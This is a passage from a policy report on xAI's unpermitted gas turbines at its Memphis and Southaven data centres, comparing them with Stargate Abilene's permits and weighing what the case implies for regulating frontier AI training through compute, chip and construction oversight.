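The first deliveries to Southaven are the best evidence that clean turbines can be supplied quickly. Seven of the first eight, which arrived between 1 and 21 August 2025, were trailer-mounted SMT-130s with SCR, according to Qiang and colleagues. At least for the SMT-130, this makes it look doubtful that SCR is too complex for machines brought in quickly, as commenters told the EPA. The EPA set looser limits for temporary turbines in January 2026 partly because of that argument.

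But seven turbines could produce only about 115 megawatts at full rating, roughly half of what the first cluster needed. xAI had 13 by 18 December, enough for about 214 megawatts at full rating and less in practice. The turbines with SCR would therefore have come close to meeting the first cluster's needs at about the time xAI could have run them under an early permit.

xAI received only one more turbine with SCR after that. It's unclear whether it could not find others or did not look for them, since nobody required SCR. California shows that an operator can also fit it to the TM2500, the model that made up 12 of the first 13 turbines without it. In September 2021 the state certified two TM2500s for temporary use at a power station in Roseville, under an emergency proclamation. By July 2022 they had SCR, and tests measured about 2 ppm of NOx. That is ten months at most, though for two turbines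 and not dozens.

Skipping permits mattered most to xAI's speed during the 2026 expansion. Computing equipment at Colossus 2 grew from 210 megawatts to about 946 by mid-June, but the 14 turbines with SCR could together supply only about 230. If a permit had required SCR on every turbine, xAI would have had to find several hundred more megawatts of clean turbines or wait for the permanent plant.

However, a permit might not have required SCR on every turbine. Regulators weigh its cost, and for a turbine that stays a year, SCR probably costs more than the health damage it would prevent. In that case, the permit process would have delayed xAI without reducing the number of turbines it could run.

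### How Abilene got its permits

The closest comparison is Stargate Abilene, a data centre campus in Texas that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI. It has ten gas turbines on site, five Titan 350s and five LM2500s, with a combined capacity of 360 megawatts.

| | Abilene | First turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines | 10, with 360 MW | 18, with 405 MW |
| With SCR | 10 | 7 |
| Air permit | 12 days after the application | None |
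| Installation | 13 months | Four weeks to arrive, two to three months to a working cluster |
| NOx per megawatt-hour | About 0.02 kg, measured | About 0.46 kg without SCR, estimated for the 2026 fleet |
| Public comment before operation | None | None |

The measured rate comes from 21 test runs on seven of the turbines. Even if all ten ran at full power all year, they would emit only about 70 tons of NOx at that rate. Short tests miss some starts and faults, but the gap between the two sites is far too large for that to explain.

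The permit took about 12 days. Crusoe's consultant dated the application 10 January 2025, and *Federal Operating Permit*, a draft by the state regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), gives 22 January as the date of the authorisation. The application was to modify an existing registration, so the state already had some of the paperwork. The developer applied for the federal operating permit the next day.

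Work on the campus started well before that. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, which relies partly on satellite images, reports that crews began clearing land in June 2024 and started on the turbine site in December. This doesn't show that Crusoe built the power plant illegally, because clearing land generally doesn't count as construction under the permit rules and the developers had obtained some minor permits in 2024.

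Crusoe finished the turbines in January 2026, so almost all of the 13 months went to equipment and construction. The first 200 megawatts of the campus had opened in September 2025, with a grid connection that Colossus 2 did not have. xAI was faster mainly because it used an existing building and turbines on trailers, neither of which is unlawful in itself.

Texas issued the permits quickly because they were minor permits, which involve little review. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* reports that the state approved the ten turbines and 62 backup diesel generators without public notice, a comment period or an environmental study. Together they may emit more than 1,000 tons of air pollutants a year. That total combines several pollutants, so it does not prove that Abilene needed a major permit.

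The critics' better argument is that the developers applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines a year after the minor permits. The EPA's handbooks use the term "sham permits" for minor permits that precede a major one, and Bruce Buckheit, the former EPA enforcement chief, told Floodlight that one permit should have covered everything. Crusoe ordered 19 more turbines within five months of the January authorisation, which makes a late change of plan harder to believe. TCEQ replied that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules.

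Other Texas projects have moved almost as fast. Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026) reports that Misae Gas Power applied on 23 December for a permit for a 519-megawatt plant of 206 gas generators at a data centre outside San Antonio, and received it 22 days later. According to Hester's *The Great Power Secession* (2026), applicants can pay a surcharge that funds overtime and outside reviewers. Very large plants still go through a longer process. Modern Power Systems' *Final clean air permit secured for world's second largest private power grid* reports that Fermi America, which plans 6 gigawatts of gas power near Amarillo, could not start building the plant until it had its permit, and called the wait for it one of the longest in the project.

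If Tennessee and Mississippi had offered a permit like Abilene's, xAI would have lost only a few weeks. The turbines would have had enforceable limits and test requirements from the start. Residents would have gained much less, because they would still have learned about the turbines after the decision. Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the Abilene turbines, told Floodlight that her family was given no time to understand the impact. People in Boxtown made a similar complaint.

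Limits also matter only if someone enforces them. Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee who now works for the advocacy group Public Citizen, says the agency resolved 39 of more than 1,400 outstanding enforcement cases in a year. TCEQ disputes that this shows weak enforcement and cites more than 100,000 investigations in 2025.

### How common on-site gas has become

Many developers now want their own gas plants, but few have them. By August 2026 the research group Global Energy Monitor had counted 189 gigawatts of American gas capacity in development to power data centres directly, nearly double the figure six months earlier. Only 16.9 gigawatts of this capacity was under construction, according to *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026), though even that was more than nine times the capacity of the Southaven fleet at its peak.

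Most of the rest may never be built. More than half of the data centre capacity has no named turbine or engine manufacturer, and nearly a quarter has no start year. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reports that about 30% of proposed American gas projects have historically reached operation, and that Michael Thomas of Cleanview expects 20% to 25% this time. At that rate, 38 to 47 of the 189 gigawatts would be built. The true figure could be lower, because Thomas's estimate covers all gas projects and the data centre ones are among the least certain.

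The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets, reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It checked projects by satellite and found many at an early stage, according to its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the IEA's report, gives 70 gigawatts proposed and 5.6 under construction, almost all in the United States. Global Energy Monitor's totals are higher partly because they are more recent and partly because they include plants that serve a data centre but are not next to it.

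The waits behind this demand are long, at about five years for gas turbines and two to three for transformers, according to the same summary. Hester puts new transmission in Texas at five to seven years. The five-year turbine figure must apply mostly to large turbines, since Crusoe installed ten smaller ones within 13 months of ordering. Developers are also switching to piston engines, which manufacturers can deliver sooner. Engines now make up 45 of the 189 gigawatts, more than three times as much as six months earlier.

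xAI seems to be unusual in having run so much capacity without permits. Of the roughly 2,000 megawatts of on-site power that Thomas counted in operation at American data centres by mid-2026, xAI had 1,498. If the total includes Abilene's 360 megawatts, which have permits, only about 140 are left for every other developer. Some of those may be temporary or unpermitted units, and a national count could easily miss a few trailers, but it could hardly miss another Southaven.

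Other companies have applied before building. VoltaGrid, once thought to have supplied xAI's first generators, has asked for a permit for an engine plant to serve a data centre near Abilene, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. Minor permits are the more common shortcut. Floodlight found that at least 38 Texas data centres had used them since 2024, and that more than half had estimated NOx emissions just under the level that would have triggered a fuller review. One, a Vantage site outside San Antonio, received permission to emit 99.8 tons a year when the threshold was 100.

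### Measures to make lawful building faster

President Trump signed an executive order on data centre permitting on 23 July 2025, two days before xAI emailed Mississippi about the Southaven turbines. It covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, along with the gas turbines that power them. It directs federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews and make federal land available, and the EPA to revise its rules under the Clean Air Act and other laws. The order is apparently still in force. A county and a state handled the reviews in Memphis and Southaven, so the order could affect them only through the EPA's rules.

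In September 2025, the EPA issued guidance on what a company may build before it gets its air permit. The guidance allows the buildings' foundations, steel frames and outer walls, but not the polluting equipment, its foundations or its piping, according to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*. EPA head Lee Zeldin presented the guidance as a way to fix a "broken system", according to Construction Owners' *EPA moves to speed up power data center construction*.

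This guidance would have done little for xAI, which had bought finished buildings and was short of power. The EPA's May 2026 proposal would have helped more. According to Deceleration's *Data Centers Could Start Construction Before Receiving Air Permits*, it would also allow companies to install piping, wiring and cement pads before they receive a permit. If xAI had done that work during a seven-month review, it could have avoided much of the 67-day delay.

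Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves the requirements for the polluting equipment itself unchanged. Critics worry more that regulators will feel pressure to approve a half-built plant, but regulators in Southaven faced that pressure anyway, with the turbines already running. The EPA had planned to issue a final rule by September 2026, but the proposal came four months late, and it's unclear whether the agency has issued the final rule.

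State laws on private power supply address a different obstacle, the rules of the electricity market. A 2025 law in Utah lets very large customers buy power from suppliers other than the local utility, and one in West Virginia lets data centres run their own microgrids and exempts them from local zoning. Neither law removes the need for an air permit. Laws like these would probably have changed little for xAI in Southaven, because permission to generate its own electricity was not its main problem there.

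Texas took the opposite approach with Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025. In an emergency, the law lets the grid operator order large customers to cut their demand or use their own generators. A draft rule under the law would require customers that want a connection to deposit $50,000 per megawatt. Regulators expected to adopt the rule in the summer of 2026, but it's unclear whether they did. The deposit for a one-gigawatt site would be $50 million, which is small compared with the $35.8 billion cost of Colossus 2.

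Hester argues that the law has pushed developers to build off the grid, because a site with no connection avoids the emergency orders, the fees and the years of studies. Colossus 2, with no utility supply, would have avoided them too. A similar law in Memphis would have given xAI another reason to rely on gas turbines.

### Moratoria and local opposition

Some local governments have gone further and temporarily stopped approving data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, for example, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025. Local power to do this varies widely. Officials in Texas say they have little ability to stop the rush of data centres, according to The Texas Tribune.

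Supporters of a moratorium say it gives a community time to write rules before a company arrives. To come before Colossus 1, a Memphis moratorium would have had to pass when only a small group knew about the plans. xAI had been building for about five weeks when the public heard of the project, and at least 16 turbines were on the site a week later. A moratorium adopted that winter could have blocked or delayed Colossus 2, but a Memphis ordinance would not have applied to the turbines across the state line in Southaven. A company that moves its power plant to another state could also move the data centre.

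Opposition may be slowing the wider expansion even without formal bans. Rives and Dlin (2026) report that growth in American plans for new fossil-fuel power plants slowed in the second quarter of 2026, after two years of double-digit increases every quarter, and analysts partly blamed opposition to data centres. Global Energy Monitor's doubling covers the first half of the year, so it is consistent with this slowdown if most of the growth came before April.

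## What the case implies for oversight of AI training

None of the known permits for Colossus depended on what xAI would train there. Shelby County and Mississippi regulated the turbines' exhaust, the TVA's board decided whether to supply electricity, and the NAACP sued over air permits. The federal government cited Grok in that lawsuit as a reason to keep the turbines running, not as a reason to examine the model.

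The case tests some of the assumptions behind AI-specific oversight, because rules on AI training would have to deal with the same company, the same speed of construction and many of the same officials. It does not test such oversight directly, because nobody attempted it.

### Duties on a large developer in December 2026

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws for companies that train the most capable AI models. The three American laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). They place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and xAI, as part of SpaceX, is well above that threshold.

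Only California's law, SB 53, is in force. It covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

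A company with a cluster like Colossus can pass the threshold quickly. An H100 performs up to about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that and uses the whole cluster, it reaches 10²⁶ operations as follows:

First 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1: 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Colossus 2 in June 2026, at 1.11 million H100 equivalents: about 230,000 seconds, or under three days

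xAI took more than a year to build Colossus 2 to that size. A duty that begins with training could give a regulator only a few days before a run passes the threshold, while one that began with construction would give it many months.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with duties similar to California's but only 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). One duty can apply before training, because a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses and owners, but doesn't have to list data centres or planned training runs. A run in Memphis also might not count as development in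 New York.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois will require annual audits by independent third parties, but only from 2028.

In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. If a company has already planned the run, the notice could come before training starts, but it covers the model, not the data centre.

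The federal government relies on voluntary measures. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers may give it access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order states that this section authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The White House finished its framework for testing models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

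| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Earliest duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | When training starts | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Statement before developing a model in the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual statement identifying the developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
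| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Notice once a company knows a model will pass 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Federal framework | Voluntary | None | None |

None of these rules requires a company to tell a government about a cluster before building it. The American fines are also small for xAI, which receives $3 million from Anthropic in less than two hours under the original rental contract.

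The United States used to have a reporting rule for clusters. President Biden's October 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, if a fast enough network connected its machines. At 8-bit precision, which gives an H100 its highest standard speed, Colossus 1 passed that level in 2024:

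100,000 × 2.0 × 10¹⁵ = 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations a second

It's unclear whether the department ever received a report on Colossus. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*), about six weeks before xAI bought the site for its larger cluster, Colossus 2. Even before then, the rule only required a report and gave the government no power to refuse a project.

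### Testing the case for compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the standard argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but computing power is physical, so governments can detect large clusters, count chips and deny them to a buyer. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

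Colossus was detectable. Satellites recorded the first road work, aircraft photographed the turbines, and pipeline contracts showed how much gas had been arranged for the Southaven plant. Gauld and colleagues suggest that satellites with global coverage could find similar plants in other countries by their NO2. But the team first detected the Southaven plume in December 2025, about two months after the first cluster at Colossus 2 started. A cluster with grid power or clean turbines would produce no such plume.

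Detection also gave little warning in 2024, because only 89 days passed between the first visible work at Colossus 1 and the first training run. For the first six weeks, an observer would have had to guess that a new road at an empty factory meant an AI cluster. Once the site was public, lawyers had enough evidence to complain about the turbines within weeks, but Memphis had no authority that would act on it.

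The case supports the claim about chip supply more strongly. Nvidia supplied all the GPUs and the network, so one company knew the approximate size of the first cluster before Memphis did. Nvidia had also allocated the chips for Colossus 2 before xAI could pay for them.

Counting chips from outside is harder. Public figures for Colossus 2 in mid-2026 ranged from at least 440,000 GPUs to the 770,000 given by Gauld and colleagues, a figure that probably includes Colossus 1. Sales records could settle the number only if they showed where the chips went as well as who ordered them. In 2024, CNBC reported that Nvidia had reserved chips for Tesla but sent them to X and xAI at Musk's direction.

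Even an exact count of chips can't show what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes "compute accounting", in which a data centre operator logs workloads and shows that enough chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. To check that a declared job took place, inspectors could rerun part of it at a data centre both sides trust.

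This would be demanding at Colossus 2. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes the whole cluster about 63 hours, or 0.7% of a year, so an operator would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours to rule out such a run. A higher threshold would make the task easier, as would another idea in the same paper, dividing the chips into small groups linked too slowly to train a model together. That division could suit a site that only runs finished models, but it would defeat the purpose of one built for training.

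The approach also assumes that frontier training needs large clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether developers could train on hardware spread across many smaller sites. It suggests countering this with chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protections, and reporting thresholds based on memory as well as computing power.

The Colossus case doesn't show whether such evasion would work, because xAI had no AI rule to evade and had good technical reasons to keep its chips together. But some companies in Texas applied for data centre air permits just below a threshold, so if a reporting rule started at a certain number of chips, some companies would probably build sites slightly too small to trigger it.

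### Can a rich company outrun the rules?

The most common reading of Memphis is that a company with enough money can finish a cluster before a government writes or enforces a rule, without leaving the country. The dates give this some support. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, ten days after xAI announced its first training run in Memphis, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models for another two years. In that time xAI completed Colossus 1 and built Colossus 2 to nearly a gigawatt.

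American states moved a little faster. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about 18 months after it passed, which is longer than xAI took to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt. California was faster, with its law taking effect just under a year after the bill was introduced.

The delay in Memphis came from how regulators classified the turbines and from the time needed to challenge them. Slow lawmaking wasn't the cause, because the relevant law was decades old. The case is strong evidence that a company can build faster than regulators enforce existing rules, but only weak evidence that rules can't be written in time.

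Governments can also act after a cluster is finished. The EU can restrict access to its market however quickly a company builds, and the duties California imposes on developers continue for as long as they train and release models. Acting late matters most if the danger comes from training itself or from using a model inside the company, because a ban on release would not prevent it. It also matters if other businesses and the military have come to depend on the cluster, as they did at Colossus 2.

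### Chips as the point of control

If land and power permits come too late for oversight, the obvious alternative is to review chip orders. xAI found substitutes for almost everything else that could have slowed it down, but not for Nvidia's chips. Chips must also be ordered months before delivery, so a government that reviewed the orders would have had more time than one that waited for construction.

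This is a sound argument about engineering, but Memphis provides no evidence that a chip control would work in practice, because no American rule restricted a domestic sale of this kind. Such a rule would need definitions, and the turbine dispute shows how much can depend on one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a proposed global registry of chip production and sales, which would begin with a definition of a high-performance AI chip. Manufacturers would have a reason to design products just outside that definition, so regulators would have to keep updating it.

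Renting is a larger gap. Anthropic took over Colossus 1 without buying chips, finding a site or installing a turbine. A check on purchases would have applied to xAI two years earlier, when it was planning to train Grok. To track changes like this, a government would need reports on large rentals as well as sales.

Existing chips are also a problem, because a control introduced now would limit the next cluster but not the chips already in Memphis. xAI could go on training with those for years.

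### Would the same officials enforce a new rule?

A more pessimistic view is that oversight failed in Memphis and Southaven because officials lacked the will to act, so new rules would work no better under the same officials. This view fits the federal government's conduct since January 2026 better than it fits the regulators' first decisions, which the legal exemption largely explains.

The administration's AI policy gives little reason to expect it to be stricter about training. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Musk, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres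 despite local concerns (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Roll Call had reported no consensus in Congress on regulation (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

Other officials have been more willing to act. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. Those requests are not penalties, and it's too early to tell how firmly any of these authorities would treat a company that refused to comply.

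If a lack of will was the main problem, the new American AI laws are a concern because they don't let private groups sue when regulators don't. The Clean Air Act does, and the ruling against xAI's exemption came from such a lawsuit. New York's AI law expressly creates no private right to sue, and in California and Illinois only the attorney general can seek the penalties. An AI developer in a state reluctant to enforce its law would therefore face less legal risk than xAI did in Southaven.

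There are arguments for leaving enforcement to the government. Judging whether a company has managed catastrophic risk takes expertise and access to confidential information, and private lawsuits could punish honest disclosure. The laws do protect employees who report violations. That protection may matter more for AI than for air pollution, because outsiders could photograph xAI's turbines from a plane but have no similar way to watch a training run.

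### Where the comparison with air pollution breaks down

Air law may also be a poor guide to AI law. A permit writer can calculate the NOx from a turbine before anyone installs it, compare the result with a legal limit and require SCR. Nobody can predict in the same way what a model will be able to do, and no standard equipment removes 90% of the risk. A regulator reviewing Colossus 1 in March 2024 could have examined a building and a chip order, but not a model.

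An AI regulator may have more time to act than an air regulator, because a turbine pollutes whenever it runs, while a cluster may do no harm until a developer trains or uses a dangerous model. But switching off a turbine stops its pollution, whereas switching off a cluster won't bring back a finished model that someone has stolen or published.

Air permitting and AI oversight also call for different authorities. A county health department has no expertise in AI, so it would make little sense to give it power over training because a cluster needs turbines. Air permits would be an inconsistent check on training, since a developer with a good grid connection might never need a large one. Even perfect air regulation in Memphis would have delayed xAI by perhaps three months, without limiting what it could train.

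Some parts of the case, however, have little to do with air. Officials used an exemption to let equipment start before review, then left that equipment out of the review, and customers came to depend on the site during the legal dispute. The same could happen under an AI law that, for example, exempted "temporary" clusters or let a company begin training while its application was pending.

### Proposals that would act earlier

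*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a fairly complete system in which companies would report large data centres, notify the government before a frontier training run and share the results of safety tests. Only developers that accepted oversight could train potentially risky models. Most companies would have no duties, because few can afford training runs above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

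The table applies these ideas, along with a chip registry and a construction licence, to the dates at Colossus 1.

| Measure | When it could have applied | What the government could have done | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of chip purchases | Probably before May 2024 | Learned the buyer and the number of chips | Disclosure of commercial orders |
| Notice of a planned site | About March 2024 | Learned the location and power demand | Less secrecy in land and tax negotiations |
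| Licence before construction | Before late April 2024 | Refused the project or set conditions | Delay |
| Notice before a training run | Before 22 July 2024 | Asked for safety tests and security checks | Frequent notices, with little time to act on each |

Reporting chip purchases would be fairly cheap, because Nvidia and its large customers already keep the records. The global registry would add surprise audits and the power to deny licences to exporters whose reports looked suspicious. It would require governments to share sensitive data about an industry in which they compete. A domestic register of large orders would be easier to set up, and would have been enough to identify xAI's plans.

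Giving notice of a planned site would also take little effort, but its effect depends on who receives it. Some Memphis officials knew about Colossus 1 before the public did and had agreed to keep quiet. A confidential notice to a federal AI office could have informed the government without giving residents any more time to respond. Publishing the notice would have helped residents, but it might have raised land prices or exposed security details.

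A licence is the most expensive measure in the table and the only one that could have stopped construction by itself. At Cleanview's rate, each month of delay to a one-gigawatt site would cost $830 million to $1 billion in revenue. Sastry, Heim and colleagues warned that badly designed compute controls could threaten privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power. Large companies can also afford lawyers and long reviews more easily than smaller rivals. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

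A construction licence would also have to cover uses that nobody had planned at the time of building, such as Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1. It could sensibly require good security, records of large workloads and notice of new tenants, but it couldn't certify that every future model would be safe. A government would need a second check before training or release to do that.

Senators were negotiating a check of the latter kind in September 2026. Their draft bill would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would apply whether a developer owned or rented its chips. It would also override state AI laws, so oversight would depend more on the federal government, which sided with xAI on the turbines.
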